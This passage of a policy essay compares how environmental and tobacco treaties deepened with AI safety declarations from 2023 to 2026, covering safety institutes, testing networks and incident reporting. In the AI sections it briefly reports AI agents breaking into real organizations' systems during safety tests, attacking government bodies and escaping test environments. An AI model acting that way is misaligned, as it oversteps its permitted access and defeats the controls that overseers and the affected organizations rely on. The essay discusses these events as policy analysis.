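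The protocol also threatened outsiders, because members had to stop trading in CFCs with non-members. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country 4, and losing all its trade in CFCs and goods containing them would cost it 10. If members account for a share s of that trade, the country does better to join when

10 × s ≥ 4

The country therefore joins once members account for 40 percent of the trade. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries with at least two thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it. If their share of trade was similar, the country would have lost about 6.7 from the first day by staying out. The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that trade measures of this kind were essential to the protocol's success. But their effect is hard to separate from that of financial aid, because China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had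 agreed to pay for their switch.

The ozone case is good evidence that a modest binding treaty can become stricter when it includes regular scientific review, a threat of trade restrictions and financial help. The Vienna Convention had neither the trade threat nor the financial help, and there is much less evidence that it changed anyone's position.

### Acid rain

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is a better test, because it brought most of the polluting governments in from the start. Sulphur dioxide from power stations in Britain, Germany and eastern Europe was falling as acid rain on Scandinavian lakes and forests. According to Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, the polluting countries staunchly opposed targets for cutting it, and the convention had no numerical goals or timetables. Members only had to "endeavour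 to limit" pollution, and to consult one another and share research. Protocols then supplied the numbers:

| Year | Protocol | What members agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Helsinki | Sulphur emissions 30% below 1980 by 1993 |
| 1988 | Sofia | Nitrogen oxides no higher than in 1987, from the end of 1994 |
| 1994 | Oslo | A different sulphur cut for each country, such as 80% below 1980 by 2010 for Britain |
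| 1999 | Gothenburg | National ceilings for 2010 on sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds |
| 2012 | Gothenburg, amended | New cuts by 2020, with fine particles added |

The Oslo protocol used an idea called the critical load, which is the most pollution that a forest or lake can absorb without significant harm. Governments agreed to close 60 percent of the gap between this limit and what was actually falling. If an area received 10 units of acid a year and could tolerate 4, the gap was 6, and the target was

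10 − 0.6 × 6 = 6.4

The target was therefore still well above what the area could tolerate. To save money, governments had also left the most sensitive 5 percent of each area out of the calculation. Byrne still considers this better than equal cuts for everyone, because it directed the largest cuts to where they would do the most good.

Alongside these promises, Europe's emissions of acid-producing gases fell by 45 percent between 1980 and 1994. But Benveniste and colleagues found that most West European governments had committed to large reductions before negotiating any protocol. In 1983 Finland, Sweden and Norway called for cuts of 30 percent, and West Germany, Austria and Switzerland called for 50 percent. German voters were alarmed by reports that the Black Forest was dying. France joined the campaign after calculating that its new nuclear power stations would cut its sulphur emissions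 anyway. Byrne notes that other scholars attribute the 30 percent cut mainly to the decline of heavy industry and changes in energy policy.

These governments and their allies, known as the 30% Club, signed a declaration in 1984 and got the same 30% figure into the Helsinki protocol a year later. Byrne credits the declaration with shaming uncooperative governments and shaping the protocol, though Britain, Poland, Spain, the United States and Yugoslavia still stayed out.

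Britain is the one reluctant government the convention may have influenced. The country was the largest foreign source of the acid falling on southern Scandinavia, and Thatcher refused for several years to accept targets. She began to soften in 1986 and described acid rain as a real threat in a 1988 speech to the Royal Society. Her successor's government signed the Oslo protocol in 1994.

Benveniste and colleagues found that the internal debate dealt mostly with pressure from Germany, Scandinavia and the European Community, disputes among scientists, and the growing number of environmental voters. The British Green Party won 15 percent of the vote in the 1989 European elections. The coal miners' defeat in their 1985 strike made it easier to burn less coal, and in the 1990s privatized electricity companies switched to North Sea gas because it was cheaper. A 1988 European Community law on large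 power stations also forced Britain to make cuts it had rejected under the convention. The convention probably helped the Scandinavians keep the subject on the agenda, but several other pressures could have produced the same result.

I would give the convention more credit for the quality of the later targets. Calculating critical loads for all of Europe required a common network of monitoring stations and years of joint work among scientists. The monitoring began in the 1970s, before the convention, but the convention gave scientists and officials a permanent place to work together.

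Governments were less successful with nitrogen oxides. At Sofia in 1988, twelve of them went beyond the protocol by pledging to cut these gases by 30 percent by 1998, but only three did. Byrne suggests that the signatories had less reason to comply because campaigners had pushed for this declaration, while Scandinavian governments had led the sulphur one. The source of the pollution probably mattered too, because much of Europe's sulphur came from a limited number of power stations, while a large share of its nitrogen oxides came from millions of cars and lorries.

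Governments began another revision of the Gothenburg Protocol in 2023. They aim to halve the damage to health and ecosystems by 2040, compared with 2015, according to *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, a report by the Swedish campaign group AirClim. Britain wants the protocol's technical rules on ammonia from farms to be voluntary guidance, while other governments want them to keep their formal status. AirClim does not expect an agreement before the end of 2027. It also expects the new commitments to add little to existing European Union requirements, so the next protocol may again be shallow for EU countries.

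### The climate treaties before Paris

The climate convention of 1992 copied this method with much wider membership. Its goal was to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but rich countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. By 1995 governments agreed that this was too weak and began to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol, in which rich countries promised to cut their emissions in 2008–12 to about 5 percent below 1990 levels on average.

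So far the sequence resembles ozone, but the convention's wide membership caused problems. The convention had listed the rich countries in an annex, which helped governments agree on it but later hindered a stricter agreement. In 1995 governments agreed that only the listed countries would get new duties. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that left developing countries without commitments.

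Some Kyoto targets were also easy to meet. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but they had already fallen by more than a third when Soviet industry collapsed. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in a 2016 article that all 36 countries that took full part met their targets, nine of them by buying credits from abroad. The United States and Canada, which needed much larger cuts to meet their targets, were not among the 36.

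In 2012 governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013–20. Japan, Russia and New Zealand did not take on any, and the amendment took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. By then governments had moved to the Paris Agreement. The climate regime had become stricter but covered fewer countries under Kyoto, then became broader and less strict again under Paris. Benveniste and colleagues attribute the failure at Copenhagen in 2009 to the high cost of the changes and to disputes about how to share them. Fifteen years of regular meetings had not built enough trust to overcome either problem.

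### The tobacco convention

The tobacco convention is a fourth case, and here governments made the convention itself fairly demanding. The members of the World Health Organization adopted it in 2003, it took effect in 2005, and it now has 183 parties. They must require health warnings on at least 30 percent of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet within three years, and ban advertising within five years as far as their constitutions allow. Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention started with specific duties and deadlines, but it does not penalize countries that stay out. The United States has signed but never ratified it.

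The tobacco convention's only protocol so far deals with smuggling. Governments adopted it in 2012, it took effect in 2018, and it has about 70 parties. Parties must license manufacturers and mark every packet so that officials can trace it. These are real obligations, but governments want to stop smuggling anyway because it costs them tax revenue. No protocol has dealt with the harder questions of tobacco taxes and sales.

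The parties have done more through non-binding guidelines. In 2008 they recommended that governments consider plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours. Australia introduced it in 2012, cited the convention when tobacco-producing countries challenged it at the World Trade Organization, and won. When the tobacco company Philip Morris sued Uruguay over its packaging rules, the arbitrators accepted in 2016 that a small country could rely on the evidence behind the convention instead of doing its own research. In such cases a convention makes it easier for willing governments to go further, though it doesn't make reluctant ones do so.

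Evidence on smoking is mixed. In 2019, Steven Hoffman and colleagues studied cigarette consumption in 71 countries and found no sign that the global decline sped up after the WHO adopted its tobacco convention in 2003. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries and rose in poorer ones. In a 2017 study of 126 countries, Shannon Gravely and colleagues found that smoking rates fell by about 1.6 percentage points more for each additional major measure, such as a smoking ban, that a country fully adopted. Both findings could be true if the measures work but many governments adopted few of them, or would have adopted them without the convention. The second study may also overstate the effect of the measures, because governments may be more likely to introduce smoking bans where people are already quitting.

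### Starting small instead

Case histories can't show whether another design would have worked better. Downs tried to find out by comparing treaties. In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), he, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom developed his criticism of lawyers such as Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, who thought that governments' preferences change as they deliberate together, and that a soft start without threats brings in the governments that most need persuading.

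Downs started with fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Fourteen began with wide membership, soft duties, near-unanimous decision-making and no coercive enforcement. Seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted more members later. He measured each agreement's depth by how much its members' behaviour had changed since they signed it.

The median agreement that started small was 53 percent deeper than the median agreement that started soft, a difference that remained significant after Downs allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The agreements that started small also increased their membership by an average of 308 percent, to about four times its original size. Downs concluded that a small, strict agreement may grow faster than a large, weak one deepens. He suggests,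 for example, that integration in the European Community might have gone much more slowly if France and Germany had waited to persuade Britain.

This is useful evidence against assuming that a wide, soft start is best, but the comparison has serious weaknesses. Its measure of depth uses conditions at signing as the baseline, so the Helsinki sulphur protocol would get credit for cuts that came from closing factories and building nuclear power stations. The comparison also covers only seven agreements, and a treaty that starts with few members can multiply its membership more easily than one that starts with most of the world.

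The most important objection, as with the IMF's Article VIII, is selection bias. Governments may have written the fourteen soft agreements for problems they already disagreed about, so the design may not explain why some achieved little. Downs acknowledges that starting small is not always feasible, since an agreement that leaves out the countries causing the problem may achieve nothing.

The acid rain and ozone treaties don't fit neatly into either group. A broad convention on acid rain kept reluctant governments involved, while a smaller group signed the sulphur protocol without them. The Montreal Protocol started with 24 countries and the European Community and included a trade threat from the beginning, much as Downs would recommend. A comparison of treaty designs can depend on whether a researcher counts the Vienna Convention separately, which makes it look like a soft agreement that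 did almost nothing, or together with the Montreal Protocol, which makes it look like the start of a great success.

### When agreements deepen

The political scientists Laurens and Hollway argue that governments are more likely to revise an agreement when they get new information about their partners' behaviour and preferences and about the environment. This fits the 1988 ozone report well. It fits climate change less well, because scientists have supplied a great deal of alarming information and governments still abandoned the Kyoto approach. Comparing the four regimes suggests some other conditions:

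| | CFCs | Sulphur in Europe | Tobacco | Greenhouse gases before 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Fairly few large sources | Few big companies, many growers | No |
| Cheap alternatives | Soon after 1987 | Gas, nuclear power and cleaner coal | Not needed, but smokers are addicted | Few |
| Threat to outsiders | Trade ban | None in the convention, but EC law bound its members | None | None |
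| Scientific shock | 1985 and 1988 | Dying forests in the early 1980s | Old news by 2003 | A gradual build-up of evidence |
| Did duties deepen? | Yes, for everyone | Yes, for a smaller group | Mostly through guidelines | Yes at Kyoto, then reversed |

The pattern is plausible, but four cases can't show which condition matters most. The conditions also affect one another. Companies look harder for alternatives when they expect a ban, and governments find it easier to threaten outsiders when a ban would do little harm to their own exporters.

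The 2016 Kigali amendment is a rough test of the list, because HFCs barely affect the ozone layer and there was no new ozone hole to frighten governments. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed limits in 2009 because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. A handful of chemical companies made most of them, American firms had patented replacements, and the amendment bans HFC trade with non-parties from 2033. Governments took seven years to agree, and by January 2026 the amendment had 172 parties, including the United States, where more than twenty Republican senators had voted for it. A scientific shock may therefore matter less once governments trust the regime and have cheap alternatives.

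Kigali is also the closest thing to a binding global limit on a greenhouse gas that applies to rich and poor countries alike. Governments achieved it by moving HFCs, the part of the climate problem most like CFCs, into the ozone treaty. No similar treaty limits the production of coal, oil or gas. These fuels have many more producers, and their largest exporters would lose a great deal of income under such a limit.

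## What governments have promised on AI safety

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI. Since 2023, governments have signed a series of declarations on AI safety, nearly all without legal force. Companies have made promises at some of the same meetings, and a group of them signed a White House accord in September 2026, but only the companies can keep or break those promises.

Each government writes its own climate pledge (NDC), whereas governments that join an AI declaration all sign the same text. But these texts leave each government to decide most of what it has promised. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, for example, governments agreed to build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that their approaches might differ.

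### Eight texts in three years

In these texts, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models.

| Text | Signatories | What governments undertook | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study the risks together, write their own policies and build public expertise | Read each country's policies, though the text sets no standard for them |
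| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Support AI safety institutes and connect them in a network | See whether the institutes and network exist |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Try to propose risk thresholds before the next summit | See whether governments published any |
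| Council of Europe convention on AI, opened for signature September 2024 | More than a dozen countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Make AI use respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Read the reports each party must submit |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | More than 60, including China but not the US or Britain | Support open, safe and sustainable AI and keep discussing how to govern it | Hardly at all |
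| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organizations at first, including the US and China | Support voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capacity | See who joins the initiatives |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission, without the US or China | Mostly asks others to act | Hardly at all |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Six or nine governments, without the US or China | Publish test results and protect whistleblowers | See whether the results and reporting channels exist |

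Only two of these, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, include both the United States and China. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The New Delhi text included no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). This fits Benveniste and colleagues' finding that weak agreement among governments tends to produce vague statements.

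The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the eight designed to be legally binding. The Council is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. It takes effect once five signatories, at least three of them Council members, ratify it. Each party must report within two years of joining and regularly after that. But the convention does little about the most advanced models. It excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use, and each government may choose how to deal with private companies. The Biden administration signed it in 2024, but the United States has not ratified it.

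The Trump administration declined to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, and Vice President JD Vance warned there against "excessive regulation", according to DW (2025). Britain did not sign either, but a British spokesperson complained instead that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

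### The call at the United Nations

By September 2026, AI agents had broken into the systems of real organizations during safety tests, and several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. On 21 September, during the United Nations General Assembly in New York, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The list published by Finland's president has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland appears twice because its president and prime minister both signed. The Dutch government's version listed 21 countries the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

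The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call specifies no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime. The United States and China were not among the signatories, nor were Britain and France, which both have important AI companies.

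A leader who signs such a call promises very little, because most of its requests are to others. Germany's chancellor, for example, could take no action on AI and still keep his word. But the call does commit its signatories to a public position, and campaigners could ask any of the 20 governments why it has not made testing mandatory at home.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of whom joined by video. Governments and companies then signed a joint text, which the French presidency calls the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration.

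Official lists of who signed the Paris declaration differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

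According to the Canadian page, the list is still being updated, so Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone may have signed later. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six governments on the evening after the Dutch page appeared. The Dutch list also matches the attending leaders named in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which cites a French statement. The three governments may therefore have taken part without signing.

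The wording of the governments' undertakings varies in strength:

- They agreed, along with the companies, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.
- They committed to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.
- They recognized "the need to ensure" that laws clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. ABC Color reported this as a commitment to clarify it, which is stronger than the text.
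- They saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting serious incidents.

The promise to set up channels for whistleblowers is the easiest to check, because a channel either exists or doesn't. It adds little for Finland, France and the Netherlands, because a 2019 EU directive already required them to set up such channels, though not specifically for AI. It may require more of governments outside the EU. The repository seems to require a bigger change, because no such collection existed, but it has no deadline, and each signatory decides which findings are sensitive.

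The signatories also promised to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. A government that has not set or recognized any standards can therefore keep this promise without doing anything.

The companies' promises were more specific. They agreed to disclose the known risks of their models and to have ways of shutting the models down, including during training. Google and Meta did not sign, and the Canadian technology site BetaKit points out that nobody has yet explained how to enforce the commitments.

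The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended but did not sign. Six days later the United States and nine other governments signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The US government was evidently willing to sign a joint text on AI that month, but not one on safety.

### The institutes founded after Bletchley

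The most likely effect of these declarations is the creation of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. They cost money, and none existed under that name before the Bletchley summit, where Britain launched the first. By the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed, according to India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

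The Bletchley signatories agreed that their work would include "developing relevant public sector capability", but they did not promise to found institutes. At Seoul the leaders said they supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes, according to the Australian Government's page *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). For a government that already had an institute, this was a promise to support something it had already set up.

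To estimate the effect, we can compare five of the institutes with what their governments already had or planned.

| Country | Institute | Before the Bletchley summit | Early funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | A taskforce on the same subject, from April 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce |
| United States | Announced November 2023 | An order two days earlier told the federal standards agency, NIST, to develop ways of testing AI | Up to $10 million for 2024 |
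| Japan | February 2024 | Leadership of G7 talks on rules for AI developers | Set up inside an existing agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A university research centre on trustworthy technology, from 2022 | S$50 million for the original centre |
| Canada | November 2024 | A national AI strategy and research institutes | C$50 million over five years |

The British government announced its taskforce two months before it announced the summit, so the summit didn't prompt the work, though it may explain why the work became permanent. When the taskforce became an institute, the government promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. But Britain hosted the summit, and its ministers had wanted both the summit and the institute.

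In the United States, NIST would probably have tested AI models anyway under President Biden's executive order. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American AI safety institute in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, which suggests that the summit influenced its timing and perhaps its name. Singapore gave an existing centre a new role.

Japan and Canada are better evidence of an effect, because neither had announced a government body for testing advanced models before Bletchley. They may have copied Britain, as poor countries copied one another's science offices in the 1960s. But all these governments had also seen ChatGPT gain a huge number of users within months of its release in November 2022, which could have led them to set up institutes without any declaration. Canada's 2024 budget included C$2.4 billion for AI, mostly for computing power, and only about 2 percent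 of it went to the institute.

By the end of 2024, only about six of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration had an AI safety institute (the five in the table and South Korea). These were rich countries with large technology industries, which were the most likely to found one even without the pledge.

Australia offers the clearest sign that a declaration itself influenced a government. It signed the Seoul Declaration but founded no AI safety institute for eighteen months. Campaigners argued that it had promised one, although the text makes a weaker commitment. In November 2025, ministers announced an institute that would open in early 2026. But the government may already have been planning one, and AI had become a much bigger political issue by then.

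None of the five institutes began with the legal power to make a company hand over a model. They tested what companies shared under voluntary agreements. The European Commission's AI Office can, by contrast, demand information from developers and fine them under the EU's AI Act. But the Commission proposed that law in 2021, and EU governments and the European Parliament were already negotiating its rules on general-purpose models when the Bletchley summit met.

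The declarations therefore had almost no depth on the institutes, but they probably had some effect on when governments founded them and how long they lasted. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but both kept testing models.

### What the institutes' network has produced

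Ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to connect their institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (published by the UK government, 2024). The network first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the EU, but not China, as members. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not join separately from the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed.

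In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Declaration abbreviates the new name to NAAIMES.

The best-known results are three joint testing exercises, all from before the change of name. In each one, several institutes ran tests on the same models and compared their methods:

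1. In November 2024 they checked general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
2. In the first half of 2025 they tested safeguards in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.
3. In July 2025 they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answering questions, for leaks of sensitive information, help with fraud and dangerous cyber skills.

The exercises showed that small choices, such as how testers phrase a question or who grades the answer, can change a test's result. This is useful to know, and an institute working alone might not have discovered it. But the exercises were small, and a company could ignore the findings.

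The network has achieved less on the other parts of the Seoul plan. In 2024 the leaders wrote that their cooperation "may include" monitoring AI safety incidents and sharing information about models. In November 2026 the Paris signatories were still considering whether a mechanism for incidents would help. They also wrote that the network "can play" a role in making test results comparable, which suggests the results are not yet comparable enough.

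### The missing national target

No government has made an AI safety pledge that sets a national target outsiders can measure and a date for reaching it, as many NDCs do.

The Seoul ministers came closest to a firm commitment. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit of February 2025. This called for something new, because governments had no agreed thresholds. The EU's AI Act did set a threshold, but it was for the amount of computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to the model's danger.

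The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds. The September 2026 call mentions thresholds but defines none, and Stanciuc reports that the signatories in November did not agree on any shared risk limits. Some officials may have drafted proposals in private, but 27 countries and the EU shared the ambition, so nobody could say which government had failed.

A national target might be a promise to test a certain number of models before release. Suppose a government expects companies to release ten frontier models in its country in 2028, and its institute would test six of them beforehand without any pledge. Against this baseline of six, a pledge to test nine would have a depth of 3, and a pledge to test five would have a depth of −1. Outsiders could count the tests, but the government could also reach nine by making each test shorter, much as China met a carbon target by changing the data.

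Governments do set dated targets for building AI. In January 2025, for example, Britain said it would increase its public computing power at least twentyfold by 2030. Safety is harder to express as a single number, but ministers could have promised a specific number of tests or a deadline for publishing results.

Campaigners have mostly asked for common rules instead of national targets. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to make those limits enforceable. The French group CeSIA, one of the organizers, said the Paris Declaration "lacks teeth". By late November 2026 governments had not agreed on any such limits.

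## Which mechanisms could work for AI safety pledges

No government has made an AI safety pledge with a national target and a date, so researchers have no results to study. But each mechanism depends on conditions that we can check for AI, and some mechanisms might already be working through the vaguer texts that governments have signed.

### Public pressure after the incidents of 2026

Domestic mobilization needs a promise that people can check, groups that are free to press their government, and a government with something to lose. In 2026 many democracies lacked only the promise. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, attributes the growing pressure on the British government to legislate partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese also attributes it to a series of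 reports that AI agents from American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026 and at first showed little interest in AI. By early December he had promised to take personal charge of defending Britain against the risks of AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who attributes the change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute. Neither Breese nor Ough gives the Bletchley Declaration as a cause. The letter could be an indirect link to Bletchley, since the summit there may have helped make the institute permanent.

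Australia's parliament also held a hearing on AI in October 2026, and Illinois passed a law on auditing AI developers. Illinois doesn't sign international declarations, so its legislators had no pledge of their own to keep. The clearest case of people citing an AI declaration to press their own government is still the Australian campaign for an AI safety institute, which relied on a generous reading of the Seoul text.

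Campaigners have had slightly more to work with since November. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), the civil society groups LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri signed the Paris Declaration alongside governments and companies. Next year, they could ask the Canadian or Norwegian government where its whistleblower channel is. The public is already pressing governments, so this mechanism could start quickly if a government promised to deliver something equally easy to check by a set date.

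### Britain's missing AI law

A pledge can enter national law if it contains something a statute can require and a majority in parliament wants it. The AI declarations mostly contain nothing a statute could require. The Seoul ministers' risk thresholds could have gone into a statute, but governments never agreed on what they should be.

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit but still has no law on frontier AI. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, wrote that the government wanted to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill.

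The next day the MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban work on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. He intended it as a first step towards international rules. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Less than a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

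Narayan then told an audience at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a large language model in Britain, and that the country lacks the necessary data centres and energy. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, says Narayan overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training.

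By 12 October the minister had changed his emphasis, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reports that the government was still only considering a duty to report incidents. He also reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found no new power, timetable or duty on developers in the government's plans.

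Seven months after hosting the Seoul summit, South Korea passed a general AI law that requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. This resembles the finding that countries hosting climate conferences pass more climate laws. But the Korean parliament was already considering drafts before the summit, and two of the other hosts, Britain and India, have passed no such law. At most, hosting a summit seems to speed up a law that a parliament already wants.

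### Orders to officials

A leader's international pledge can function as an order to officials if it is specific enough for ministries to write plans and if officials expect someone to check the results. China met both conditions for its climate goals, at least formally, but has not met them for AI.

China's main early AI rules did not result from international pledges. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on synthetic images and video in January 2023, and those on public generative AI services in August 2023. All three came before the Bletchley summit and deal largely with online content, which the summit declarations hardly address.

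A better test may come from the meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi also heads the commission that commands China's armed forces, so they could treat his promise as an order. He had already agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so part of the promise was not new. Outsiders can count solar panels, but they would struggle to check whether an army follows this rule.

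Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Without these details, a Chinese ministry can't write a plan. If Chinese regulations in 2027 cite the agreement and add new duties, it will be reasonable to think the promise had some effect.

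An international promise has already created work for British officials. Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to develop a global code on AI. In his October speech, Narayan said that the AI Security Institute would help shape technical standards and that the government would publish its first list of priorities that afternoon. The promise probably explains the timing of the list, though British officials had been working on standards for years.

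### Sharing tests and slowing down

A shared target can coordinate governments if one government's action makes acting cheaper for the rest, as in the example with ten governments. Shared tests meet this condition. Suppose designing a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon costs £6 million, and running it costs each institute another £1 million. An institute working alone pays £7 million. Each institute pays £4 million if two share the design, and £2 million if six share it.

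A common format for incident reports has a similar advantage. If one government records every AI agent that escapes its test environment and another records only escapes that cause damage, nobody can compare their figures. Each government that adopts the same definition makes the reports more useful to the others. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris signatories saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents. They suggested that their repository of findings could also include testing tools and protocols.

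Slowing the development of AI is different, because a country that carries on may gain more when others slow down. In the terms of Myerson's game, carrying on while the other country slows down might be worth 60, against 50 for slowing down together. An advocate of slowing down can reply that carrying on is also dangerous at home. If a government subtracts 20 for the risk of an accident in its own country, carrying on is worth only 40, less than slowing down together. The incentive to carry on therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe their own companies' models are.

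American policy in November 2026 followed this division closely. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. On 16 November, just before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. After the trip, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead and that competition would not affect the agreement on military use.

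Even when coordinating requires little sacrifice, governments need to agree on a date and a standard. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué on the Paris meeting gave no timetable, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Shared tests and incident reports still have the best prospects of the mechanisms considered here, because governments can gain from them without trusting one another much. A pledge to slow down would need far more trust or some means of punishment.

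### Learning depends on access

The joint exercises of the AI safety institutes show that governments can learn from one another how to test AI. The main limit is access to the models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the British institute was testing frontier models again by October 2026, after the United States had blocked testers abroad. An institute that depends on permission from foreign companies and a foreign government can lose its access at any time.

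In the Paris Declaration, developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can keep this promise by giving testers the access they already have, so it requires almost no change.

Test results are also hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties and the research behind them, cites the British institute's own view that current tests can't certify a system as safe. It also describes Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may not be able to either, because making a weapon takes more than answers. Righetti recommends designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such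 as a randomized trial of whether people without training could do the work with a model's help.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let a network of institutes pause development of models above a certain size if the risks were unacceptable. This power could serve as a penalty default, because a company that withheld information would risk a pause. No institute in the network can do this now, so a company with a worrying result has little reason to share it. Governments that want to learn from each other can do so until a company or the American government refuses to cooperate.

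### Whether the leading governments accept the norm

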